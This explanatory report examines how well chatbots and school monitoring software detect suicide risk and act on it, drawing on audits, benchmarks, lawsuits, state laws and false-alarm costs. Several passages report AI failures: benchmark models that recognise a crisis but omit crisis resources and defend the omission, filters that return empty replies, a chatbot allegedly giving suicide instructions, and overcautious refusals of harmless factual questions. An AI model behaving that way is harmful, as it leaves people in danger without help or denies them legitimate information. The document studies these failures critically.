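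### When a second layer helps

The researchers argue that a mental-health chatbot needs both a conversational model trained to handle risk and an independent detector. They also warn that errors can compound in a system with several layers. Whether errors compound depends on how the layers are connected.

Ash's classifier shows a banner only if both of its stages detect risk. In a hypothetical example, if the first stage caught 95% of risk cases and the second confirmed 90% of those, the classifier would miss 14.5% of risk cases. Microsoft's cascade had the same problem, because its second check removed false alarms but could not recover missed cases.

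The classifier and the chatbot back each other up, because a user needs only one of them to respond. If the classifier misses 14.5% of risk cases and the chatbot fails in 3.75% of the cases it misses, the user gets no crisis resources in about 0.5% of risk cases.

Multiplying the rates like this is valid only if the second rate is measured on cases that the first layer missed. Suppose the chatbot failed in 3.75% of all risk cases, and the classifier missed every one of those too. The end-to-end miss rate would then be 3.75%, the same as for the chatbot alone. Slingshot's researchers measured the chatbot on the classifier's misses, so their result of 77 out of 80 is good evidence that the two layers fail on different conversations, at least among those the judge could recognise.

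In one case, a user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours stood for the level of danger. Black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". Later the user wrote only in code. The classifier did not flag those messages because they did not explicitly mention suicide or self-harm, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

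Operators need to test both the classifier alone and the whole system. Testing only the classifier would count this user as a miss, but testing only the whole system would not show that the classifier had failed. If the chatbot is compensating for a classifier that misses between 15% and 40% of risk cases, an update that made the chatbot slightly worse at detecting risk could leave many more people without help.

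### Why benchmarks were not enough

The researchers also cite the coded messages as one reason to audit live conversations, since few test writers would think to invent them. They present such audits as a complement to testing before release, and they ran four published benchmarks too. The benchmarks compared Ash's conversational model, without the classifier, with general models including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken these general models.

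Two of the benchmarks barely separated the models because all of them gave safe responses nearly every time. A third used prompts written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave potentially harmful responses to 6.2% of these prompts, compared with 18% to 52% for the other models. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not show how the other models would perform inside a carefully configured product.

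The fourth benchmark contained 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had grouped by how risky a direct answer would be. Ash almost never directly answered questions in the two riskiest groups. But it also answered questions in the safest group only 5% of the time. These included how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and the three GPT-5 models answered them every time. Avoiding a harmless factual question is much like a false alarm, but a test that measures only caution would count it in Ash's favour.

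Live audits find failures only after they have happened to someone. The transcripts contain sensitive disclosures, so Slingshot can't publish them, and outsiders can't relabel the 80 risk cases or look for others. People who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't.

### The company's interest and the revised wording

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and the other two are at Northwestern University and New York University. The company had raised $93 million by the time it launched Ash, according to *Slingshot AI Launches Ash* (Pennic, 2025). *Are AI therapy chatbots safe to use?* (The Star, 2025) reports that Slingshot stopped marketing Ash as a therapy chatbot in September 2025 and had not tested it in a clinical trial. A company psychologist cited favourable research on Ash at a US Food and Drug Administration hearing in November 2025. In its slides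 for the agency, Slingshot AI disclosed a salaried and equity position in the company.

Slingshot therefore had good reason to want a low miss rate, but it published enough detail for readers to calculate higher rates. Its interest is mainly a reason to be wary of how it chose and described its headline figures, and the wording changed between versions.

The earliest version reported a false-negative rate of "0/20,000 (0%)" for suicide risk, although clinicians had read only 344 of the 20,000 conversations. The January 2026 preprint of *Beyond Simulations* dropped that percentage but still described the three self-harm misses as "edge cases" more than true false negatives. The revised version counts all three as false negatives and describes their unusual features separately. This is fairer because a hotline number that arrives two sessions later may still be useful, but the user did not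 have it when they first needed it.

The revision also added the random sample of 600 and limited the claim about suicide to cases confirmed "within the audit pipeline". Even that claim is weaker than it sounds. Three of the 80 confirmed cases involved only self-harm, so at most 77 involved suicide risk. Even with no misses among those 77, the chatbot could still fail in about 4% of the suicide-risk cases that get past the classifier, according to the rule of three.

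The January version called 0.38% a "lower bound" on the true rate, but the revision no longer describes it that way. The warning that there could be more misses was right, but the lower bound applies to the number of misses, which is at least three. The share of all conversations that were misses could easily be below 0.38%, because that figure leaves 19,200 conversations out of its denominator.

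In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel called the findings "reassuring" but said nobody knows how many cases the judge missed. Insel directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, but Pennic lists him as a member of Slingshot's advisory board, so he is not fully independent. He compares Ash with human care, where roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder and most deny suicidal intent when asked. The comparison shows how hard suicide is to predict, but it is a lenient standard for Ash, which only had to respond to signs of risk in what users wrote.

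Insel is more sceptical about the crisis resources themselves, and sees little evidence that showing someone a hotline number works. In the one study of uptake he mentions, about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody verified how many called. If few people call, the crisis resources Ash gave in 77 cases helped less than they appear to have, and the three misses did less harm. Insel would prefer chatbots to connect people directly with a crisis service, or to alert a human when the risk is high.

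## Chatbots that recognised risk and did not act on it

A system can recognise risk correctly and still do too little about it. ChatGPT Health, for example, told a man with suicidal thoughts to see a doctor within two days but did not always show him its crisis banner. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) measured how often general-purpose models recognise a crisis but leave out part of the response. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

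Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages for 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. Each of 25 models wrote all of its own replies, and the researchers ran every conversation three times.

Every conversation has its own rubric, a list of about ten yes-or-no criteria for a good reply. A language model drafted most of the rubrics, and clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20. In one invented example, acknowledging the person's pain has a weight of 12 and giving the 988 crisis line number has a weight of 18. If those were the only criteria, a reply that did only the first would score 12/30, or 40%. Three language models judged only the final reply, deciding each criterion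 by majority vote.

The best model earned 88.4% of the rubric's weight and the median model 71.4%. Replies that clinicians had written or revised earned 98.7%, but only the clinicians could see the rubric.

### From recognition to action

The main finding does not use the weights. A conversation counts as recognised if the final reply meets every criterion for identifying the crisis. If the same reply fails at least one criterion about resources, such as naming a particular crisis service or safety step, the conversation falls into what the researchers call the recognition-action gap. The first and last counts below were calculated from the published ones.

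| Outcome | Conversations | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric covers both recognition and resources | 53,475 | 100% |
| Met every recognition criterion | 36,337 | 68% |
| Met every recognition criterion but missed a resource action | 12,824 | 24% |
| Met every criterion of both kinds | 23,513 | 44% |

The headline figure of 35.3% (12,824 of 36,337) covers only conversations in which the model recognised risk. It is a poor way to compare models because it leaves out the 32% of conversations in which the model failed to do so. The weakest model recognised risk in only 322 of about 2,140 conversations and missed a resource action in 69.6% of those. The strongest recognised risk in 1,786 and missed a resource action in 15.9% of them. Across both steps, the strongest model met every criterion in about 70% of conversations and the weakest in about 5%.

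Recognition is also the step the rubrics define least clearly. Clinicians gave the same verdict on only 75% of the recognition criteria, apparently because some wanted the reply to name the danger, while others accepted one that acted on it without naming it. Some of the 32% may therefore be replies that handled the crisis well.

### Why 35.3% is not the share left without help

A conversation falls in the gap if the final reply misses even one of the resource criteria. For example, a reply that urges someone to call a friend and a therapist still fails if the clinician also asked for a crisis line. The final reply met some of the criteria in 4,834 of the 12,824 conversations and none in the other 7,990. A reply that met none may still have recommended more general help.

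Rein and colleagues therefore read a random sample of 200 of these conversations and looked for any encouragement to contact a crisis line, emergency services, a professional or a trusted person. The last column multiplies their results by 35.3% to give shares of all recognised conversations.

| What was missing | Share of the 200 | Share of all recognised conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 41.5% | 14.6% |
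| Any route to human help in the final reply | 18% | 6.4% |
| A route adequate to the risk, anywhere in the conversation | 8% | 2.8% |
| Any route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 5.5% | 1.9% |

So about one in 50 recognised conversations offered no human help, rather than one in three. The 5.5% comes from only 11 conversations, and its confidence interval is 3.1% to 9.6%, so the share of recognised conversations without human help could be between about 1.1% and 3.4%. A language model also did the first round of reading, although it agreed with a researcher on whether there was any route to human help in 19 of the 20 conversations that the researcher checked blind.

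The 18% figure is higher than the 5.5% largely because it counts only the final reply. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the model had suggested human help earlier and did not repeat it. A crisis number from two messages ago is still on the user's screen, so 5.5% is the better estimate of how many people would have received no suggestion of human help. The 18% is more relevant to a service that wants the model to repeat a crisis number as the danger grows.

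The gap appears in clinicians' labels as well as the automated judges'. In a set of 300 conversations labelled by both, the clinicians' majority put 84 of the 221 conversations where the chatbot recognised risk (38.0%) in the gap, and the judges put 38.6% there. Rein and colleagues cite a study with a similar result, which tested ten general-purpose models on VERA-MH, Spring Health's benchmark. The models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. Both tests use simulated users, so neither measures how often this happens with real users.

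### Why the models left resources out

A model might omit a crisis line because it fails to detect that one is needed, or because it rates the reply as better without one. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers showed 22 of the models one of their own failed replies beside a clinician's reply that met the criterion, and asked which was better to send. They also showed the models the criterion and asked which reply met it.

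About 85% of the lost weight was on criteria that a model could apply correctly when told about them but did not treat as making a better reply. Only 4% was on criteria it could not apply. When explaining their choices about resources, the models explicitly defended leaving them out 39% of the time. These results suggest that developers could close much of the gap by changing what models aim for, without improving detection. But part of the disagreement was about style, since the models preferred the alternative reply 34% of the time when another model wrote it, compared with 10% when a clinician did.

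The models may sometimes be right not to act. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line that the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Every conversation in DistressBench involves someone in distress, so the benchmark can't show how often a model that always recommended a crisis line would do so needlessly.

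There is more reason to doubt the ranking of models than the gap. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first, and Meta owns a large stake in Scale AI. The model also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 for all the models, and a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion. Adjusting for length moved it to seventh, though this may overcorrect, because including a safety plan makes a reply longer. The gap varied little with length, from 36.5% for the shortest quarter of replies to 33.7% for the longest.

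A content filter that recognises risk can also leave the user without a reply. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts (7.5%), and the records showed that a content filter had blocked them. Replies were blocked in 39 of 114 attempts where the user was growing more agitated, but in only 1 of 120 about planning a suicide. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned an empty reply in only 1.7% of attempts. An operator who counted blocked replies as safe responses would have recorded all of these empty replies as successes.

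### What the Raine complaint alleges about flags

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The case partly concerns what the company did with its own flags. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, sets out their allegations, and no court has yet decided whether they are true. *Raine v. OpenAI* is one of many such cases. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that the court had coordinated a number of them into a single California proceeding. In November 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described the families as still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

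According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image that Adam sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The lawyers allege that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, directed Adam to safety resources or sent the messages to a human reviewer, but that its systems never stopped a conversation. They contrast this with requests for copyrighted text, which ChatGPT refuses.

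If these counts are right, a lower threshold would have made little difference. Even a threshold of 90% would have produced 23 flags, and one would have been enough if flags had led to review. However, a score shows only how the filter rates a message, not whether anyone at OpenAI saw it at the time.

The complaint also describes a case in which the classifier failed to detect the risk. In the hours before he died, Adam sent a photograph showing what he had prepared. It scored 0% for self-harm, although he had discussed the same method dozens of times. A filter that scores each item separately can't use that history, but a monitor that kept a record for each person could have escalated the case long before he sent the photograph.

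Such a monitor would have to count flags per person rather than track the share of messages flagged. According to the complaint, Adam's flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, while his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. Flags and use grew by roughly the same factor, so the share of his messages that raised a flag may hardly have changed. A monitor that tracked only that share could have missed the steep rise in flags.

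The lawyers also quote OpenAI's documentation as claiming up to 99.8% accuracy at detecting self-harm content. A filter that never flagged anything would be more accurate than that on ChatGPT's live messages, because so few of them show suicidal thoughts.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes the filing's claim that ChatGPT pointed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals".

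OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The statement does not mention the flagged messages. The family's side rejects the argument about referrals. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, told PolitiFact that OpenAI was disingenuous to shift liability, because ChatGPT had also given Adam instructions and offered to write a suicide note.

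Both sides' numbers could be correct. ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times while the moderation system flagged 377 messages, without anyone outside the conversation learning of either. An audit like Ash's, which checked only whether the user got crisis resources, could count many of Adam's conversations as successes even if harmful replies followed. The case therefore depends on what else ChatGPT told Adam and on whether OpenAI should have done more than repeat a referral that was not working.

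Repeated referrals may also become less dependable as a conversation goes on. In an August 2025 post quoted in the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

Models also scored lower on longer conversations than on single messages in two sets of tests. The complaint cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions and 73.5% on conversations with several turns. In DistressBench, the models averaged 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations. In both cases the longer conversations may simply have been harder, so the results don't establish why scores fell. Rein and colleagues had clinicians rate each turn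 to find where replies began to go wrong, but the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance, and the researchers withdrew the analysis.

### The referral decision before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Even when a classifier flags a conversation, human reviewers may decide that it falls below their threshold for action. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada for content about violence, and the company banned the account. Staff considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided against it because the conversations did not meet the company's standard for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

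OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. Later that month, it told the Canadian government that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, since a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would have referred the account under the new criteria. These statements come from the company, not from a court or an inquiry, and they do not establish that a referral would have prevented the attack.

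In classifier terms, the software flagged correctly, but the reviewers' decision made the final result a miss. The ban was an action, but it did not alert anyone who could have intervened.

The right threshold for referral depends on how many other people wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, so one terrible outcome can't show where it should have been. Suppose one in 2,000 such accounts belonged to a future attacker. Referring all of them would be worthwhile only if missing an attacker was worse than making 1,999 needless referrals. Many people would accept that ratio for a mass killing if a referral meant a quiet check by an officer with mental health training, but fewer would if it meant armed police at the door, which can itself cause harm. Outsiders can't judge the new criteria unless OpenAI publishes how many accounts it bans for violent content, how many it refers and what police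 find.

### How losses multiply

Each of these cases failed at a different link between a person's words and someone's help. Suppose a service detects 95% of the people who need help, refers 80% of those it detects, and reaches 90% of those it refers. The share who get help is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684,

or about 68%, although no single step performs worse than 80%. Out of 1,000 people, the classifier misses 50, the service fails to refer 190 whom it detected, and another 76 receive a referral that never reaches them. The sensitivity of 95% accounts for fewer than one in six of the 316 people who get no help.

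Improving the weakest step, referral, would help the most people. Raising the referral rate from 80% to 90% would help about 86 more people per 1,000, while a perfect classifier would help 36 more.

As with Ash's two layers, the service has to measure each rate on the people who reach that step. If it had measured all three rates separately on everyone at risk, the share getting help could be anywhere from 65%, if each step failed different people, to 80%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible.

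All three percentages are invented, and the real ones are mostly unknown. Zuromski and colleagues at Crisis Text Line found almost no research on how well deployed consumer chatbots detect suicide risk as conversations unfold. They argue that giving a young person a phone number is not enough, because it leaves the next step to them. When clinicians tried to contact people flagged by a mental-health chatbot, they reached only 42% of them. Replacing the invented 90% with 42% lowers the share who get help to 32%.

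Failures after detection also affect how sensitive the classifier should be. If a service counts a miss as equal to 20 false alarms on the assumption that every detected person gets help, but only 72% do (0.80 × 0.90), catching a case is worth 14.4 false alarms. The threshold for flagging then rises from 4.8% to about 6.5%. If clinicians reach only 42% instead of 90%, the ratio falls to 6.7 and the threshold rises to about 13%, provided false alarms still do as much harm. Better follow-up would help the people the classifier already detects and justify making it more sensitive.

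OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. In 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that estimate still holds, it amounts to about 1.35 million people a week. At the invented rates above, about 67,500 of them would go undetected, and about 427,000, including those undetected, would get no help.

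OpenAI has since added alerts that don't depend on the user calling for help. Parents who use its parental controls, introduced in September 2025, receive safety notifications about their teenagers, and adults can name a trusted contact to be alerted. These alerts work only if they have been set up in advance. If one in ten at-risk adults named a contact, even perfect detection and review would leave the other nine without such an alert. Some of the people most at risk may have nobody to name. Zuromski and colleagues add that in some families, telling a parent could itself put a young person at risk.

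### What California and New York require

Two US states have made part of this chain compulsory for companion chatbots. These are broadly systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, bars operators from offering one without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and operators must publish its details. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service.

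Neither law sets a maximum miss rate. Both require a referral once the user expresses a risk or the operator detects one. A hotline number in the chat can satisfy that requirement, and the operator does not have to check whether the user called or to alert anyone else.

Only California's law requires regular reports to the state. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referral notifications they issued. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. The number of referrals is the only statistic about results that the reports must include. Operators must also use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to report an error rate.

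A count of referrals includes both correct referrals and false alarms but leaves out missed cases. Suppose two services each have 1,000 conversations in a year that call for a referral.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 950 | 300 |
| False alarms | 50 | 700 |
| Misses | 50 | 700 |
| Referrals reported to the state | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two reports would contain the same number, even though Service B missed 14 times as many people. A change from one year to the next is just as hard to interpret, because referrals could fall if fewer users were at risk, if engineers removed false alarms, or if an update made the chatbot worse at recognising a crisis. The count also measures notifications rather than people, so if ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources 100 times through such notifications, he alone would add 100 to the total.

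Dividing referrals by the number of users would not show how many users needed a referral but did not get one. Operators would also have to review a random sample of conversations and report the results, as Slingshot did for Ash.

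## School monitoring software and the cost of false alarms

Schools in the United States have used software to flag pupils' private writing for years, so they can show what false alarms do to people. Gaggle, one of the best-known vendors, scans what pupils write, search for and store on school laptops and accounts, at any hour. When its algorithm finds possible signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, it sends a screenshot to the company's human reviewers, who alert the school if the problem looks serious. In an emergency they phone school officials, and in rare cases, if nobody answers, they may ask police to check on the pupil. About 1,500 districts with some 6 million pupils were using Gaggle in early 2025, according to Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*

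Not every vendor has people check the flags. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that sell school monitoring software. Ten described automated flagging with AI, but only six mentioned a team of human reviewers. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock outside school.

### 1,200 alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

Vendors rarely disclose how often their alerts are wrong, so the best figures come from public records. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, introduced Gaggle in November 2023. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press analysis of the district's data, found more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. That is about two false alarms for each alert with some substance.

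That ratio is not worrying in itself. Cerebral's staff said they would accept 20 false alarms to avoid one miss. Gaggle was also far more selective than the keyword filter the district already had. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports that in the first weeks, while both systems were running, the old filter produced 546,572 detections and Gaggle produced 408, of which 188 became alerts.

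The case against Gaggle therefore depends less on how many alerts were wrong than on the consequences of each one. In Lawrence, these were mostly embarrassing. Staff called photography pupils to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged their photos for nudity and deleted them. Pupils who had kept copies showed that it was a false alarm. The district later adjusted the settings.

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. The chat ran through her school email account, which Gaggle monitored, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required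 her to have a psychological evaluation.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the software is meant to catch early warning signs before a problem reaches the police, and that the school had not used it that way. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence to the police. A vendor may set its threshold assuming that an alert will lead to a quiet conversation, but it doesn't control how the school or the state responds.

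It is unknown how many pupils in danger Gaggle failed to flag in Lawrence, Kansas. In a records request published as *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, William Budington asked the school district for any audit of the software's efficacy or bias. The district had no audit, only a summary of how many alerts it had received. Gaggle said intellectual property concerns prevented it from answering fully.

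The district no longer uses Gaggle. Nine current and former pupils sued over the monitoring in August 2025, and the district asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, partly because it had dropped the software. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district did not tell the court it had moved to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a judge has since ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees for breaking the state's open-records law. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

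### Evidence that alerts lead to help

Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and the superintendent at the time credited it with saving lives. Gaggle (2021) described one such case in a letter to the US Senate. After an alert, school staff and a police chief hurried to find a pupil's contact details and reached her mother, who got to her just as she was about to swallow a bottle of pills. If that account is right, the girl would probably have died without the alert. The risk of missing a case like hers is why many school boards accept so many false alarms.

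Counsellors describe less dramatic benefits. One in Vancouver, Washington, reported to Bryan and Lurye receiving three or four alerts a month. In about half the cases the district contacted parents immediately, and the families often hadn't known. Another counsellor there said even a false alarm gave her a chance to meet a pupil she didn't know.

The best measurements come from parents, not schools. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, surveyed users of MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's phone and alerts the parent. Of 217 parents who were at least slightly concerned by an alert, 69 (32%) said it was how they first learned that their child might be at risk, and 156 (72%) said it had made them closer to their child. The researchers did not ask the children. They also excluded 73 parents, a quarter of those who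 completed most of the survey, because the alert had not worried them at all. An earlier screening question was meant to exclude such parents, so the true share of alerts that do not worry parents may be higher. Some of those parents could have been wrong not to worry, though, because parents tend to report fewer suicidal thoughts and behaviours in their children than the children do.

Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that school monitoring software measurably lowers suicide rates or violence, and a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. In its answer to Budington, Gaggle cited a survey in which school staff estimated that safety platforms had prevented a median of one suicide for every 200 pupils over two years. At that rate, the software would have prevented 30,000 suicides among Gaggle's 6 million pupils.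 Staff can't know how many pupils would have died without the software, so the survey measures their confidence in it more than its effect.

A large number of alerts does not prove over-flagging. In Vancouver, about 10% of pupils were the subject of an alert in a year. Burke and colleagues cite figures showing that about 20% of US high-school students have seriously considered suicide, so even a perfect detector might flag many pupils. We also can't tell from the number of alerts whether Gaggle flagged the right pupils.

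### How well each harm is documented

Needless contact with police or hospitals is the most serious harm, but the evidence for it is limited to individual cases and a few counts. In Polk County, Florida, officers reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may have been in real danger, and the published figures do not separate them from the rest. An attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic, though this is testimony rather than a measured rate. False alarms from other school systems can be just as harmful. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* describes a lawsuit alleging that armed police handcuffed four teenagers in Maryland after a camera system mistook a bag of chips for a gun.

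Loss of privacy is better documented. When reporters requested records about the software in Vancouver, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents without password protection. The documents included poems, diary entries and role-play with chatbots, and at least six may have revealed to school officials that a pupil was gay, transgender or struggling with gender identity. In Durham, North Carolina, the school board dropped Gaggle after hearing that an alert about self-harm had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family.

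Raising the alert threshold would reduce this harm but not remove it, because a correct alert can expose as much about a pupil as a false one, and the software still scans every message. The Lawrence school district's lawyers argue that pupils have no reasonable expectation of privacy on school platforms, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. Even if the court agrees, alerts can still harm pupils by revealing their secrets to their families.

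The evidence that monitoring stops people disclosing is mostly anecdotal. A pupil in Oklahoma told Bryan and Lurye that after learning about Gaggle she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor said pupils find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them. The adviser to the Lawrence High School newspaper said in the paper (LHS Budget, 2024) that pupils now see administrators as "spies", and a columnist for News From The States predicts that pupils will learn to hide their feelings. Burke and colleagues do cite research in which young people name fear of hospitalisation as a reason for not telling their parents about suicidal thoughts. But none of these sources compares how much pupils disclosed before and after monitoring began. In one counterexample, from a district near Seattle, a pupil who may have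 been a victim of trafficking asked for help by writing messages so that staff would see them through Gaggle.

If monitoring does discourage disclosure, greater sensitivity could increase the number of misses. Suppose 1,000 pupils would write about suicidal thoughts on a school account, and the software catches 90% of them, or 900. The vendor then lowers the threshold to raise sensitivity to 95%. If the extra false alarms lead 10% of the 1,000 to stop writing, the software catches 95% of the remaining 900, or 855. The change increases the number caught only if fewer than about 5.3% stop writing (1 − 0.90/0.95). The vendor would measure higher sensitivity either way, because the pupils who stopped writing would not appear in its flags or in a random sample of messages.

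Alert fatigue, as researchers call it, could undo the gain in the same way. If staff who used to act on every alert began to overlook one in ten, they too would help 855 pupils instead of 900. The overload is documented in Lawrence. Staff had expected alerts to be rare, and some of those who received them had not been told what they were. Only nine of the first 188 alerts were urgent, and the superintendent apologised for notifications that interrupted people's time off. No one measured whether staff responded more slowly or missed anything as a result.

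Alerts also take money and time that schools could spend directly on pupils. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors.

### Language models that flag harmless conversations

Replacing older software with a language model would not necessarily solve the problem. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. The models had to label each conversation harmless or assign it to one of eight categories of harm. An annotator had classed 465 as harmless and 1,658 as harmful, the latter mostly because of how the companion behaved.

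False-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 90%. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest rates, along with the most accurate model. Ren and colleagues don't publish miss rates, so the last column gives the miss rates that their other figures imply.

| Model | Harmless conversations flagged | Accuracy across nine categories | Harmful conversations labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 3% | 53% | at most about 59% |
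| GPT-4o | 25% | about 86% | at most about 12% |
| Mistral-medium-3 | 90% | 78–79% | 0% |

Mistral's model let no harmful conversation through, but it did so by flagging nearly everything, including 417 of the 465 harmless conversations. Its accuracy still looks respectable because most of the conversations were harmful. Qwen's model had the fewest false alarms but put about 59% of the harmful conversations in the wrong category. Some of those may have gone into another category of harm, which would still raise a flag, so it missed at most about 59%.

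These rates would probably be lower in live use. Ren and colleagues kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models had labelled unsafe, so the harmless ones were unusually easy to mistake for harmful. But the published figures don't fit this selection rule. If each harmless conversation had been flagged by at least four models, the six false-alarm rates would add up to at least 400%, but they add up to 268%. The prompt asked for both a safe-or-unsafe label and a category, so the screening may have used one answer and the scoring the other.

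Other tests found that models tend to over-flag, as the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test did. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models flagged between 10.7% and 16.2% of 3,000 items as crises, and compared with a psychologist, they over-flagged more often than they under-flagged. The researchers consider this the right kind of error for a screening tool, because a false alarm only requires a person to take a second look.

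Some over-flagging comes from an explicit policy. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* describes a system that treats any uncertain sign of crisis as present. It raised false alarms in 48.1% of the cases without a crisis, compared with 28.4% for a language model acting as judge. On 500 borderline but mostly harmless health prompts, a revision of the system increased the share of replies it blocked from 6% to 16%. The researchers trace most of the increase to reworded instructions that produced more unusable answers, which the system then treated as signs of danger. They have no evidence on whether the policy catches any crisis that a less cautious one would miss. The two clinicians on the team knew about the false alarms and chose to keep the policy.

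Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, the judge in that study flagged 55 as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it correctly identified one in 54 of those 55. Better instructions might therefore remove many false alarms without reducing sensitivity.

Even an excellent classifier raises many false alarms if it reads enough messages. With a specificity of 99.9%, the number from 10 million harmless messages is

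10,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 10,000.

Ten million messages is fewer than two for each pupil Gaggle monitors. Reviewing the 10,000 false alarms at two minutes each would take about 333 hours. Sending a police officer to a child's home for each one would make the system indefensible at almost any sensitivity.

### A separate threshold for each action

The usual answer is that a service does not have to choose one threshold for everything. Suppose its staff think a crisis-line banner is worth showing needlessly 100 times to avoid one miss, but would accept only two needless police visits. Under the threshold rule from the first section, the two actions need very different levels of evidence:

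banner: 1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

police visit: 1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 33%.

For a call from a counsellor, where a missed warning is weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold is 4.8%, which is between the other two. The next table applies all three thresholds to 10,000 invented messages, assuming that the risk estimates are well calibrated.

| Estimated risk | Messages | People who need help | Response |
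|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 | Normal reply |
| 3% | 800 | 24 | Banner |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | Banner and counsellor |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | Banner, counsellor and police visit |

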